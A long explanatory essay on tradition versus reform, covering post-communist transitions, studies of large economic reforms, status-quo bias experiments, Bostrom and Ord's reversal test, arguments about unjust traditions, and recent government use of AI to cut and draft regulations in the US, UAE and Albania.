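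Supporters of rapid reform also had political reasons. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised Poland and Russia, compared himself to an emergency doctor who must act quickly to save a dying patient. A crisis may give reformers only a short time before opponents organise. Partial reform also creates opponents of further reform. A manager who can buy oil at the controlled price and sell it abroad at the world price will fight to keep the reform half finished.

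The economist Peter Murrell drew on Burke, Popper and evolutionary theories of the economy to argue for gradual reform. In *Evolutionary and Radical Approaches to Economic Reform*, he recalled that at the end of 1989 most economists favoured destroying the old institutions immediately. In *Conservative Political Philosophy and the Strategy of Economic Transition*, he objected that economists had traditionally studied end points rather than how societies change, so they could describe a market economy well without knowing how to get to one from a planned economy.

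On the evolutionary view, even a bad system contains working relationships that people need until they have built better ones. A factory manager knows which supplier will deliver, and loses the use of that knowledge if both firms are broken up in the same month. Governments should therefore let new private firms grow alongside the old state ones. This Burkean argument can apply even to communism, which was itself a wholesale redesign only decades old, because it depends only on people having arranged their lives around communist institutions, whether or not those institutions were wise.

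#### Who grew faster

Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reviewed 25 years of post-communist history and found that countries that reformed early and rapidly far outperformed those that reformed gradually on income per person and other economic measures. In Poland, the usual example of success, output fell sharply at first but recovered to its 1989 level by about 1996.

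Starting conditions could explain much of this. Poland and Estonia were close to rich western markets, had spent less time under communism than most of the Soviet Union, and could hope to join the European Union. Tajikistan had a civil war. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Russia, which people usually count as a rapid reformer, lost around 40% of its output in the 1990s, while Uzbekistan, which reformed slowly, had one of the smallest falls in output of any former Soviet republic.

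Faster reform also went with faster growth in a wider comparison. The Economic Freedom of the World index rates countries from 0 to 10 on how closely their policies fit a free market. Between 1970 and 2016, 77 countries gained at least two points. Those that took seven years longer to do so grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly, measured over the reform period and the next five years. However, most former communist countries entered the index only in 1995, so their growth figures include the recovery in output but leave out much of the earlier collapse.

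China took 20 years to gain its two points and had the highest growth of all 77 countries, at 8.6% a year. But about seven in ten Chinese workers were in farming when reform started, compared with about one in seven in Russia. China could therefore grow by letting new firms hire farm workers, while Russia had to move people out of existing state factories. China also changed quickly in some areas. Family farming replaced collective farming almost everywhere between 1979 and 1983.

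China reformed its prices gradually through a dual-track system. A factory delivered its planned quota at the official price and sold anything extra at the market price. Planned supplies continued while managers learned to trade, and the planned share later shrank. The equivalent in the school example would be a second, later bus for any school that chose to start at nine. It would cost more for a while, but no child would have to wait outside for an hour. A local peak may therefore be an obstacle only until somebody thinks of a small change that isn't in the table. However, people can abuse a system with two prices, as the manager reselling cheap oil did, and a dual track is impossible when a country changes which side of the road people drive on.

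### Large economic reforms since 1970

In the 1980s and 1990s, lenders urged many indebted countries to adopt the "Washington Consensus", a package that included freer trade, privatisation and deregulation. Many economists came to see it as a failure. In *The Washington consensus works*, Grier and Grier (2021) identified 49 large reforms of this kind across 141 countries between 1970 and 2015, defining a reform as a sudden, sustained jump in an index of economic freedom. On average, the reforms substantially raised income per person over five and ten years. According to the highlights quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020), reforming countries were 16% richer after ten years, or about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

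Terzi and Marrazzo's *Big reforms, big returns?* (2026) reached a similar but smaller estimate from 23 sets of reforms between 1961 and 2000. They compared each reforming country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to match its earlier path. After a weak start, broad reforms raised income per person by about six percentage points over a decade.

Developing Economics' *The Washington Counterfactual* (2021) criticises this kind of research, including Grier and Grier's, for using fictitious countries to override the evidence from real ones, where poverty often rose and health and education got worse. Some comparison of this kind is unavoidable, because a country in a debt crisis might have done even worse without reform. But the comparison can overstate the benefits of reform if governments tend to reform at the bottom of a crisis, when some recovery was coming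 anyway. Income per person can also rise while the poorest people lose access to clinics.

Grier and Grier's definition includes only "sustained" reforms, which may also bias their estimate upward. Suppose 80 countries reform, and half gain 10% while half lose 10%, so the average effect is zero. If half the losers soon reverse their reforms, researchers who count only sustained reforms will see 40 gains and 20 losses, for an average gain of 3.3%. The true bias could be smaller or larger, depending on how often governments abandon reforms because they are failing.

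An average also hides bad outcomes. *Underperforming reformers* (Callais and Lawson, 2024) examined 49 large, sustained increases in economic freedom and found low or negative growth after ten of them. A one-in-five chance of a poor result may be acceptable when a country's economy is already collapsing, but much less so when it is doing well.

A study of 30 reform episodes, described by the Cato Institute, found that the effects were near zero or slightly negative at first and turned positive after roughly three to five years. A government that withdrew every reform with disappointing results after two years would have withdrawn many that later worked. It could instead announce at the start that it will judge the reform in year six, and by what measure, so that supporters can't keep postponing the evaluation.

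Grier and Grier compared large reforms with no large reform, not with a series of small steps to the same place. Their result is good evidence against the view that large reforms usually end badly, but much weaker evidence about whether China or Poland chose the better route.

### Size, speed and copying

"Fast" is hard to define even for a single country. Poland freed most prices at the start of 1990 but took years to privatise its large firms, and it took ten years to gain two points on the economic freedom index. Russia took 15 years, and nearly all of its gain came from a more stable currency and lighter regulation. Both countries were fast if judged by prices, but may not have been if judged by the whole index.

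Much of the disagreement comes from treating the size of a reform, its speed and its novelty as one thing.

| Reform | Size | Speed | Tried elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's traffic switch, 1967 | One main rule, for everyone | Overnight, after four years of preparation | Yes, in most of Europe |
| French reforms in Germany, from the 1790s | Many rules | A few years | Only recently, in France |
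| Poland's transition, from 1990 | Many rules | Prices at once, ownership over years | Market economies, but not the route to one |
| China's transition, from 1978 | Many rules | Decades, with some rapid steps | Partly, by its neighbours and in local trials |
| Soviet collective farming, from 1929 | Many rules | A few years | Not on any comparable scale |

People must foresee more interactions when a reform is larger, and they have less time to notice a mistake before the next step when it is faster. But copying a tested model reduces uncertainty about how the new arrangement will work, which weakens Gaus's objection to distant arrangements. In the earlier calculation, if another country's experience cuts the typical error from 4 to 2, the best estimate of the distant arrangement rises from 4 to 5.5, slightly above the present arrangement's 5.

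Copying has limits, because rules that work in one country may depend on courts, habits or skills that another lacks. Sweden could be fairly confident in copying its neighbours and driving on the right, since drivers everywhere need much the same thing from a rule about which side to use. A government that copies a foreign bankruptcy law also needs judges who can value a company and creditors who believe they will be paid.

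The choice of cases also affects the conclusion. Scott mostly collected planning failures, whereas Grier and Grier, and Terzi and Marrazzo, studied reforms that moved countries towards markets, which were already working elsewhere. Soviet collectivisation was as large and fast as any of these reforms, and it contributed to a famine that killed millions. Their averages don't include it, so a government can't use them to predict the results of a large, fast reform that nobody has tried.

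## The charge of status-quo bias

Critics charge defenders of tradition with status-quo bias, which means preferring an option because it is the present one, beyond what the reasons for it support. Evidence about reform is often mixed enough for people to read it as they like, and critics suspect that defenders read it in favour of whatever already exists. They think people first feel attached to the present arrangement and then look for reasons to keep it, such as the idea of latent wisdom. A separate charge is that the experience stored in a tradition belongs mostly to the people it served. A slave society may have centuries of experience with slavery, but its laws and books mostly record what the owners learned.

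### How much people favour the present option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. One asked how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students saw four possible divisions presented neutrally, while others were told that one of the four was the current division. In the neutral version, 18% chose to spend 70% of the budget on cars. When that was the current division, 52% chose it, and when another division was current, 16% did.

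Across all the questions of this kind, if a share *N* of students chose an option in the neutral version, roughly 0.17 + 0.83*N* chose it when it was the present option, and roughly 0.83*N* chose it when another option was. The same pattern would appear if 17% of students always kept the present option and the rest chose as they would have in the neutral version. An even split between two options becomes about 59 to 41 in favour of the present one. If voters behaved the same way, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser do not claim, a 55% vote to keep an old law would correspond to about 46% support in a neutral choice.

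*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions online, using two samples of just over 300 Americans. It found the bias again in choices about the safety budget, an investment and a job. In both samples, the odds of choosing a given budget were at least roughly two and a half times as high when it was the present budget as when another was. But it found little or no bias in a question about the colour of a new car, where the original experiment had found it.

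The car question may differ for a good reason. To change the colour, a buyer only has to tell the dealer, and knows what to expect, as Xiao and colleagues point out, whereas changing jobs brings difficulties and risks that were left out of the question. The colour on the order form is also no evidence of which colour is better. An official might learn something from the present budget, because somebody chose it, presumably for a reason.

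Another of the original questions shows how hard it is to separate bias from sensible inference. Students had to divide scarce water between a town and the surrounding farms. If they read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, they gave it 153,000 on average. If the earlier figure was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. Their allocation rose by 47,000, less than a quarter of the 200,000 increase in the precedent. Burke might have thought they gave too little weight to the judgment of someone who had already managed a drought.

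A survey of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain this way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes how customers with reliable service and customers with much less reliable service chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service at its higher price. Some households may have adapted to power cuts or had less need of electricity, but it would be quite a coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them.

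Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a West German town that had to move because there was coal underneath it. Government planners offered scores of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople chose one very like the winding plan of the old town. Samuelson and Zeckhauser see bias here, because a layout that had grown up over centuries was probably inefficient for modern life. But this assumes the point in dispute. A defender of tradition would expect the old plan to suit the town in ways no planner had listed, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer no measurement of how well either kind of plan worked.

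The bias may also fade with practice. *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes* reports a health insurance experiment in which the status quo affected people's first choices, but the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant in later rounds. This may not apply to constitutions or marriage laws, since few people get to choose them repeatedly.

### Age as a sign of quality

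The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall tested the effect of age directly. In one of their five studies, described in Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students read an essay that gave acupuncture's age as 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years. The older they believed acupuncture was, the better they rated it. In another, 29 students looked at a painting by the German artist Max Beckmann, and those who read that it dated from 1905 found it more pleasing than those who read that it dated from 2005. That result is weak on its own because the sample was so small. Students also found a live oak more beautiful when they believed it was older.

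In the last study in *Longer is Better*, from the University of Arkansas, all the participants tasted the same chocolate. Half believed the brand had been on sale for 73 years, and half believed it had been on sale for three. Those who believed it was the older brand rated the taste more highly. When the researchers asked for reasons, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, but nobody mentioned how long the brand had existed.

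Judging acupuncture by its age could be a reasonable inference from its survival, although bloodletting shows how little survival can prove in medicine. Similarly, a chocolate brand that has lasted 73 years has probably pleased many customers. It is more worrying that people did not know age had influenced them, so they couldn't ask whether it should have, or set it aside once they had tasted the chocolate.

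Age and precedent also affect political judgements. According to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), Crandall and colleagues found that people accepted torture more readily when they read that their country's soldiers had already used it than when it seemed new. In *Perceived system longevity increases system justification and the legitimacy of inequality* (2013), participants considered capitalism more legitimate when a timeline made it look older rather than younger. In *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (2021), Blanchar and Eidelman found that how readily people treat age as a sign of goodness predicts how legitimate they think social inequality is.

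Some of these findings describe the presumption in favour of existing practice that Burkeans recommend. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 students about a rule that required either 32 or 38 credit hours in a student's main subject. The students rated how strong the reasons would have to be on a nine-point scale, averaging 6.36 for adopting a new rule and 5.34 for keeping the existing one. They set a higher standard for the change even though it would not affect them and, on average, they did not prefer the existing rule. The study doesn't show that this presumption is wrong.

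Another study in the same article is more damaging. Participants judged evidence about two city ordinances in a way that favoured the existing one, even when the evidence leaned towards change. Setting a high standard of proof doesn't require misreading the evidence, as these participants apparently did.

People who like change may have the opposite bias. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that people who resist change tended to rate long-standing things more highly, while people who accept change rated them lower. If defenders of tradition and reformers can accuse each other of bias equally easily, the accusation alone does little to settle their dispute.

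### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test to settle such accusations. They were writing about whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by safe medical means, but the test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. When someone thinks that raising the quantity would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that both would be bad, she must believe that the present amount is better than any amount close to it. Usually only a few amounts have this property, so it would be surprising if the present one happened to be among them, and she has to explain why it is. If she can't, they think there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

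English criminal juries have twelve members. Anyone who thinks that eleven and thirteen would both be worse needs to explain why twelve is best, especially since Scottish juries have long had fifteen.

Opponents of change can pass the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to giving parents more control over their children's traits, and Bostrom and Ord note that he also seems to think less control than parents have now would be better. He isn't defending the present amount, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of status-quo bias.

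Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to quantities that can be raised or lowered, but many traditions, such as monarchy, are either present or absent. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is weaker for large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain the best one. For monarchy, a rough substitute for the test is to ask a royalist whether she would introduce a monarchy if the country were already a republic. If she says no, she may be biased towards the status quo, or she may only want to avoid the upheaval of a change in either direction.

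#### Transition costs and a longer school year

Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but Bostrom and Ord concede that the United States may still be right not to switch, because switching might cost more than it gains. They also note that a country pays this cost once and then keeps the benefit. They devised a second version of their test, the double reversal test, to account for transition costs.

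Suppose a region's schools are open for 180 days a year. A critic thinks both 190 and 170 would be worse. Then the winters turn harsh, and snow closes the schools for ten days every year. The region adds ten days to the calendar so that pupils still get 180, and the critic approves. Thirty years later the mild winters return. Pupils will now get 190 days unless the region shortens the calendar again. If the critic wants to shorten it, she does think 180 days are better than 190. If she would leave it alone, she accepts 190 days as the default, and Bostrom and Ord would see a strong initial case for adding ten days even if the winters had never changed.

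They argue that this version already includes transition costs and risk, because the critic weighs both when she answers. But it includes them only partly. Suppose a school year of 180 or 190 days has a value of 10, one of 170 days has a value of 8, and rewriting the calendar and the teachers' contracts subtracts 1.

| Decision | Gain | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten days when snow closes the schools | 2 | 1 | Yes |
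| Remove them when the snow stops | 0 | 1 | No |
| Add ten days without any snow | 0 | 1 | No |

The critic approves the first change and rejects the second, which suggests status-quo bias under the double reversal test. Yet she is also right to reject the third. The test is more reliable when the gain from a change would be large compared with the downsides of making it, as Bostrom and Ord believe it would be for intelligence.

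#### Risk

Bostrom and Ord concede less about risk. Like Broad, they hold that uncertainty alone does not favour the present arrangement. Risk is a stronger reason to keep something when people could not restore it, as with the research tradition in Popper's example.

#### When selection is an explanation

If people have tried slightly more and slightly less of something and kept what worked best, it is no coincidence that the present amount is the best one nearby. Bostrom and Ord accept an explanation of this kind for the size of the human heart relative to the body. They give four conditions for it:

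- The quantity does the same job now as it did when selection acted on it.
- The trade-offs are the same as they were then.
- Selection had enough time to find the best amount.
- What selection rewarded is also what is good for people.

They think the heart may well meet these conditions but intelligence does not, because modern life makes new demands on intelligence and evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

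Some social practices meet the conditions too. For example, a baker who has sold her loaves at several prices can explain why raising or lowering her current price would reduce her earnings.

The twelve-person jury doesn't seem to have this sort of history. In 1970 the US Supreme Court called the number a "historical accident" and allowed juries of six. Eight years later it ruled that five was too few, citing studies of how well small groups deliberate. Those studies, unlike the jury's age, gave a reason not to go below six. Someone who says that selection explains a practice should be able to name alternatives that people tried and say how they did worse; otherwise they are only saying that the practice has survived.

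#### Nebel on rational attachment

All these replies assume that preferring the status quo needs an excuse. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that the preference is sometimes fully rational. He begins with Coca-Cola, which replaced its classic drink with a sweeter one in 1985. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that even loyal customers preferred the new version in blind tastings, but that the old one later outsold it three to one. Nebel argues that theories that make rationality depend on a person's own attitudes cannot plausibly condemn such a bias. Theories with a more objective standard might justify it, if it is rational to favour existing things of value, as Cohen thought.

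This defends the people who wanted their old drink back, but it does little to support the epistemic case. A woman who wants to keep an old law because she is fond of it makes no claim about its effects, and her fondness isn't evidence that it works. Bostrom and Ord make a similar distinction. In one experiment they cite, about 90% of students kept whichever gift they had just received at random, a mug or a bar of chocolate. The students may have grown to like what they had. An official who judges whether a policy is good for everyone needs better grounds than fondness. She should count people's attachment to the policy as one consideration, along with the feelings of those it harms.

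### Whose experience a tradition records

In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked appeals to the wisdom of our ancestors. Our ancestors had less history to learn from than we do, and Bentham called their wisdom "the wisdom of the cradle". He observed that people wrongly credit earlier generations with more experience because old people usually have more experience than young ones.

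Burke could answer that the common bank includes what every generation has added, up to the present one. Hayek also denied that earlier generations were wiser. Bentham's point is much stronger against people who keep a rule because its founders were wise.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill conceded that a widespread custom can be evidence of what is good for people. If societies had tried putting women in charge of men, then equality, then various mixtures, and had found that both sexes were happiest when men ruled, the custom of male rule would have some evidence in its favor. But nobody had made the comparison. Mill thought the custom began because men were physically stronger, and that the law later turned this physical advantage into a legal right.

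Mill also explained why women's silence was poor evidence of consent. Each woman lived with a man who had power over her, so women were in "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". They could not easily share their experiences with each other or rebel, so their apparent agreement fails the independence condition.

*Defending Burkeanism*, a post on the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy, argues that a tradition is more trustworthy the more widely people observe it and the longer it has lasted. Mill's argument implies nearly the opposite about widespread customs. A custom that everyone follows may have less evidence behind it than one that only half the world follows, because nobody can see what happens without it. Tworek and Cimpian discuss Chief Justice Roberts's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, in which he mentioned that the Kalahari Bushmen,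 the Han Chinese, the Carthaginians and the Aztecs had all shared the older definition of marriage. Roberts's main argument was that voters, not judges, should decide the matter. But Tworek and Cimpian note that people often infer that what is common is right, and that slavery and child labour were also common throughout history.

Slavery shows why a practice's survival is weaker evidence in its favor when the people it harms have no power to change it. Survival is evidence only about harms that would have led somebody to end the practice. If slaves cannot change the law and owners don't suffer what slaves suffer, slavery can last just as long whether slaves find it bearable or unbearable, so even a thousand years of it would be no evidence about how slaves fare. If owners profit from the harm, for example by working people to exhaustion, survival may even be evidence that slaves fare badly.

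Giving everyone a vote wouldn't entirely solve this problem. Suppose a custom benefits 80 people by one unit each and harms 20 others by ten units each. The 80 would keep it unanimously if only they decided, and it would still win by 80 to 20 if all 100 voted, even though it does 120 units more harm than good.

The charge has limits. A slave-owning society may have learned a great deal about growing sugar, and the way its planters acquired that knowledge doesn't make it false. Excluding some people also does little to weaken the case for a tradition when those who bear its risks decide whether to keep it. In Fiji, the women who taught others to avoid toxic fish during pregnancy had faced the same danger.

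#### Human nature as a fallback

A defender of a universal custom might say that it reflects human nature, so a reform that goes against it will fail. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell criticised the evolutionary version of this argument, which they call "evoconservatism", in a 2015 article, *The Limits of Evolutionary Explanations of Morality and Their Implications for Moral Progress*, and in their 2018 book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. According to evoconservatives, human morality evolved because it helped groups compete, so people can be loyal to their own group, but a morality that requires them to give everyone equal weight is unlikely to last.

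Buchanan and Powell reply that this may explain loyalty to insiders, but not why people in Britain campaigned to free slaves in distant colonies, or why many people now think it wrong to be cruel to animals. People can reflect on their moral rules and revise them. Buchanan and Powell also suggest that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response that is strongest where disease, scarcity and attack are serious threats. If so, exclusion could have been common because harsh conditions were common, and safer societies can be more inclusive.

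Burke's common bank and Hayek's selection of rules don't depend on the view of human nature that Buchanan and Powell reject, so their criticism doesn't affect most of the epistemic case. It does rule out one reason for treating an old, universal custom as inevitable. Their theory also somewhat supports caution, because if inclusive norms depend on safety and plenty, people have a reason to protect whichever institutions provide these.

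### Unjust traditions and the pace of reform

*Defending Burkeanism* was a reply to Ilya Somin, a law professor who wrote for the same blog. Somin argued that a tradition deserves no presumption in its favour if a dominant group imposed it by force. He thought people are more likely to overlook a long-standing practice's harm than its wisdom. He also argued that gradual reform prolongs an injustice and gives those who benefit from it time to organise. After the Supreme Court took a gradual approach to school segregation in the 1950s, southern states mounted what they called "massive resistance". Somin thought the rapid measures Congress passed in the 1960s worked better and led to less violence.

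The reply concedes that a practice rulers simply imposed deserves little deference, because traditions are valuable when people have criticised and revised them over time. It also concedes that small steps are wrong in an emergency or when the injustice is gross. If a city council has ten innocent people hanged every evening, reformers should not start by asking it to hang nine. The post still favours small steps in cases that seem less clear. Its author dislikes laws against drugs and prostitution, for instance, but would begin by allowing medicinal marijuana and regulated brothels in a few places.

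These exceptions would have helped slaves only if people with power had recognised slavery as a gross injustice while it still existed. The post sets aside whether people can agree on what counts as a gross injustice. Many slaveholders thought slavery was normal and even kind, which is not surprising if Somin is right about how people overlook harm. An exception for gross injustice is harder to apply to practices that one's own society takes for granted than to those of the past.

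Gradual abolition also had victims. Under Pennsylvania's law of 1780, people whose owners had registered them remained enslaved for life, and children born to enslaved mothers afterwards could be held to service until they were 28. The law may have been the strongest that the legislature would pass, and *Defending Burkeanism* accepts slow steps where the alternative is no change. But this is a political argument, and it gives no reason to think that anyone needed more evidence about slavery.

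#### Did reformers work from inside the tradition?

The best reply in *Defending Burkeanism* is that people usually overturned the unjust parts of a tradition by drawing on other parts of it. American abolitionists appealed to the Declaration of Independence, and so did the civil rights movement a century later. The women who met at Seneca Falls in 1848 modelled their own declaration on it. States then gave women the vote one at a time, which let people see the effects before a constitutional amendment in 1920. If this is right, slavery and women's exclusion show that people can correct a tradition using its own principles.

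The reply is largely true as history, although not everywhere. In the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 that destroyed slavery there, without waiting for their owners' tradition to develop. The reply also leaves out that while American criticism of slavery was growing, the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

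It can also be hard to decide which part of a tradition to follow. Defenders of slavery also quoted founding documents, since the Constitution required the return of people who escaped. In 1850 the Declaration of Independence was 74 years old, while slavery in the English colonies and then the United States went back about two centuries, so a presumption in favour of the older practice would have supported slavery. Abolitionists relied instead on a general principle of equal rights, close to the kind Burke distrusted in France.

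Women's suffrage fits the reply better. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, the year Mill's book appeared, and other places could watch the results. But Wyoming's legislators had very little experience to go on, so whoever went first had to rely on an argument from principle, or at least be willing to experiment.

Even when evidence existed, people didn't always act on it. Women in neighbouring Germany and Austria had been voting for forty years when Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a 1959 national referendum. The men accepted it only in 1971, and the women harmed by the delay had no vote in either decision.

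Reformers often find their arguments inside a tradition, as Popper and Hayek both expected. This supports knowing a tradition well and leaving people free to criticise it, but not much deference to its oldest practices, because their age did not help anyone choose between the Declaration's promise of equality and the Constitution's protection of slavery.

### Biased people and bad arguments

A person can hold a true belief because of a bias. If someone accepted Burke's claims about how traditions store experience only because she likes old things, the claims would be no less likely to be true. If her bias did count against them, some reformers' dislike of old things would count against reform in the same way.

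Findings about bias matter when people's approval is part of the evidence. Marquez argued that an institution's endurance is a good sign because people accept institutions that avoid intolerable results. If people also accept an institution because it is already there, their acceptance is weaker evidence about its results. Under the rule that fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, an option with only about 40% support in a neutral choice could keep a majority if it were the status quo. People may therefore approve of a practice because it is old, and their approval may help it last, whether or not it does any good.

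Other evidence for a tradition doesn't depend on whether people approve of it. Researchers can test moray eel for toxins, for example, even if some Fijian women trust the taboo on eating it partly because the taboo is old, much as the students preferred the older brand of chocolate.

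## AI systems as designers of laws, norms and institutions

Burkeans recommend a presumption in favour of existing rules. In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, built the opposite presumption into an AI system. The system used a language model to read federal rules and recommend which ones to delete. DOGE's guide for staff at the housing department (HUD), later released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), made deletion "the default case". Staff who overrode the tool to keep a section had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, while those who overrode it to delete one needed about one sentence.

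### Cutting and drafting rules in the United States

DOGE said in slides described in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal rules "can be deleted". It wanted agencies to finish their lists of rules to delete by 1 September 2025 and thought each could do so in under four weeks. The goal was to eliminate half of all federal rules by January 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*.

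The tool works in four stages:

1. A language model reads each section of a regulation and judges whether a statute requires it.
2. Policy staff agree or disagree, then look for clauses to cut from the sections they are keeping.
3. The software drafts the legal documents for the deletion, and lawyers edit them.
4. When the public has commented, the software sorts the comments into arguments. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

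DOGE gave the model nine criteria. The first four concern legal authority, such as whether a rule goes beyond what Congress allowed. Others cover whether it burdens small businesses, holds back innovation or merely repeats a statute. One is whether the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, but only as a "high-level policy consideration". None covers why the department adopted the rule or what has happened since. Congress often gives a department a goal and leaves it to choose the means, so a rule can be useful even if no statute requires it. Checking only whether the law requires a rule therefore falls short of the inquiry into its purpose that Chesterton wanted.

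DOGE promised to cut the work on each section by 93%. It estimated that analysing and answering 100,000 or more comments would take 12 minutes instead of ten hours. Even the ten-hour figure is implausible, since it allows about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this stage often took weeks, even for rules the department was in a hurry to issue (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*).

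Mistakes are likely at this scale. Thubron reported in July 2025 that DOGE's AI tool had misread the law (*DOGE's AI tool misreads law*). If the tool and its reviewers were wrong about only 1% of deletions, cutting 100,000 rules would mean 1,000 mistakes. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI. But courts decide whether an agency acted lawfully and gave reasons, so they may not stop a lawful deletion that does harm.

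The government has moved more slowly than DOGE's slides proposed. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the administration's July 2026 plan targeted 702 rules. The total in DOGE's slides was far larger, though the two may not count the same thing, since one regulation can have many sections. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had changed any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

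The Transportation Department plans to use AI to write rules as well as cut them. In December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 of its staff that Google's Gemini model could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to ProPublica. The department's top lawyer said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He said he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than very good. Gemini's sample at the demonstration appeared to lack the text that would have become law. The department writes rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so it could discover some mistakes through accidents.

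In both departments, people are supposed to check the output. The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. After staff cuts at the Agriculture Department, an IT official there called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If 20 reviewers have four weeks to check 5,000 sections, they have about 38 minutes for each section, including any time spent finding out why it exists.

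In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should generate no more AI text than their staff can properly evaluate, and should avoid AI where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. A lawyer can easily check whether a proposed rule fits one court decision, but to check that it fits every relevant decision, she would have to redo the research. Ascher doesn't think these problems are new, because senior officials have always relied on fallible subordinates. His doubts are about proposals to automate nearly all of a task.

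### The Emirates and Albania

The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office is to bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to connect them with court rulings, official procedures and public services, according to the Dubai Media Office. The system would track how laws affect society and suggest changes, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government hopes to cut the time it takes to make laws by up to 70%, Dubai Eye reports. In November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general still described the system as under development, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

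Parts of the plan resemble Popper's method. In a white paper summarised by Pinsent Masons, the government put coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", called for human oversight, and expected feedback to lead to guidance or small adjustments to existing laws. But if each law takes 70% less time to make, the same officials can make more than three times as many, while the effects of each law will take as long to appear as before.

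In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to keep corruption out of them. Despite the title, Diella applies procurement rules rather than redesigning them, and the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for it. Losing bidders also have a strong reason to complain about bad decisions. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, someone still has to watch the people who build and run an AI minister.

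### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In each of these cases, the government says that people remain in charge. In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people always should. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to AI far more intelligent than people, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They think refusing to hand over control would likewise become irrational once AI could prevent disasters better than anyone.

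Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

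Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing a society and AI finishing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

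The comparison with self-driving cars is less persuasive for laws. Self-driving cars make millions of separate trips and can be compared with human drivers on the same roads. Crashes are obvious at once, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better. A country has only one constitution at a time, its effects may take decades to appear, and people disagree about what it should achieve. So we may never have the kind of evidence about an AI legislator that would justify trusting an AI driver, however capable the legislator is.

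Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to rulemaking, because drafting a regulation from beginning to end is both a task and part of governing, especially if the officials who sign the draft have only half an hour to read it. His point about self-determination would hold even if the AI system knew every consequence of every law.

| Case | Who decides | How much could change at once | How people would notice an error |
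|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's tool | Agency staff and lawyers, with deletion as the default | Up to half of federal rules | Public comments, lawsuits, or harm after the deletion |
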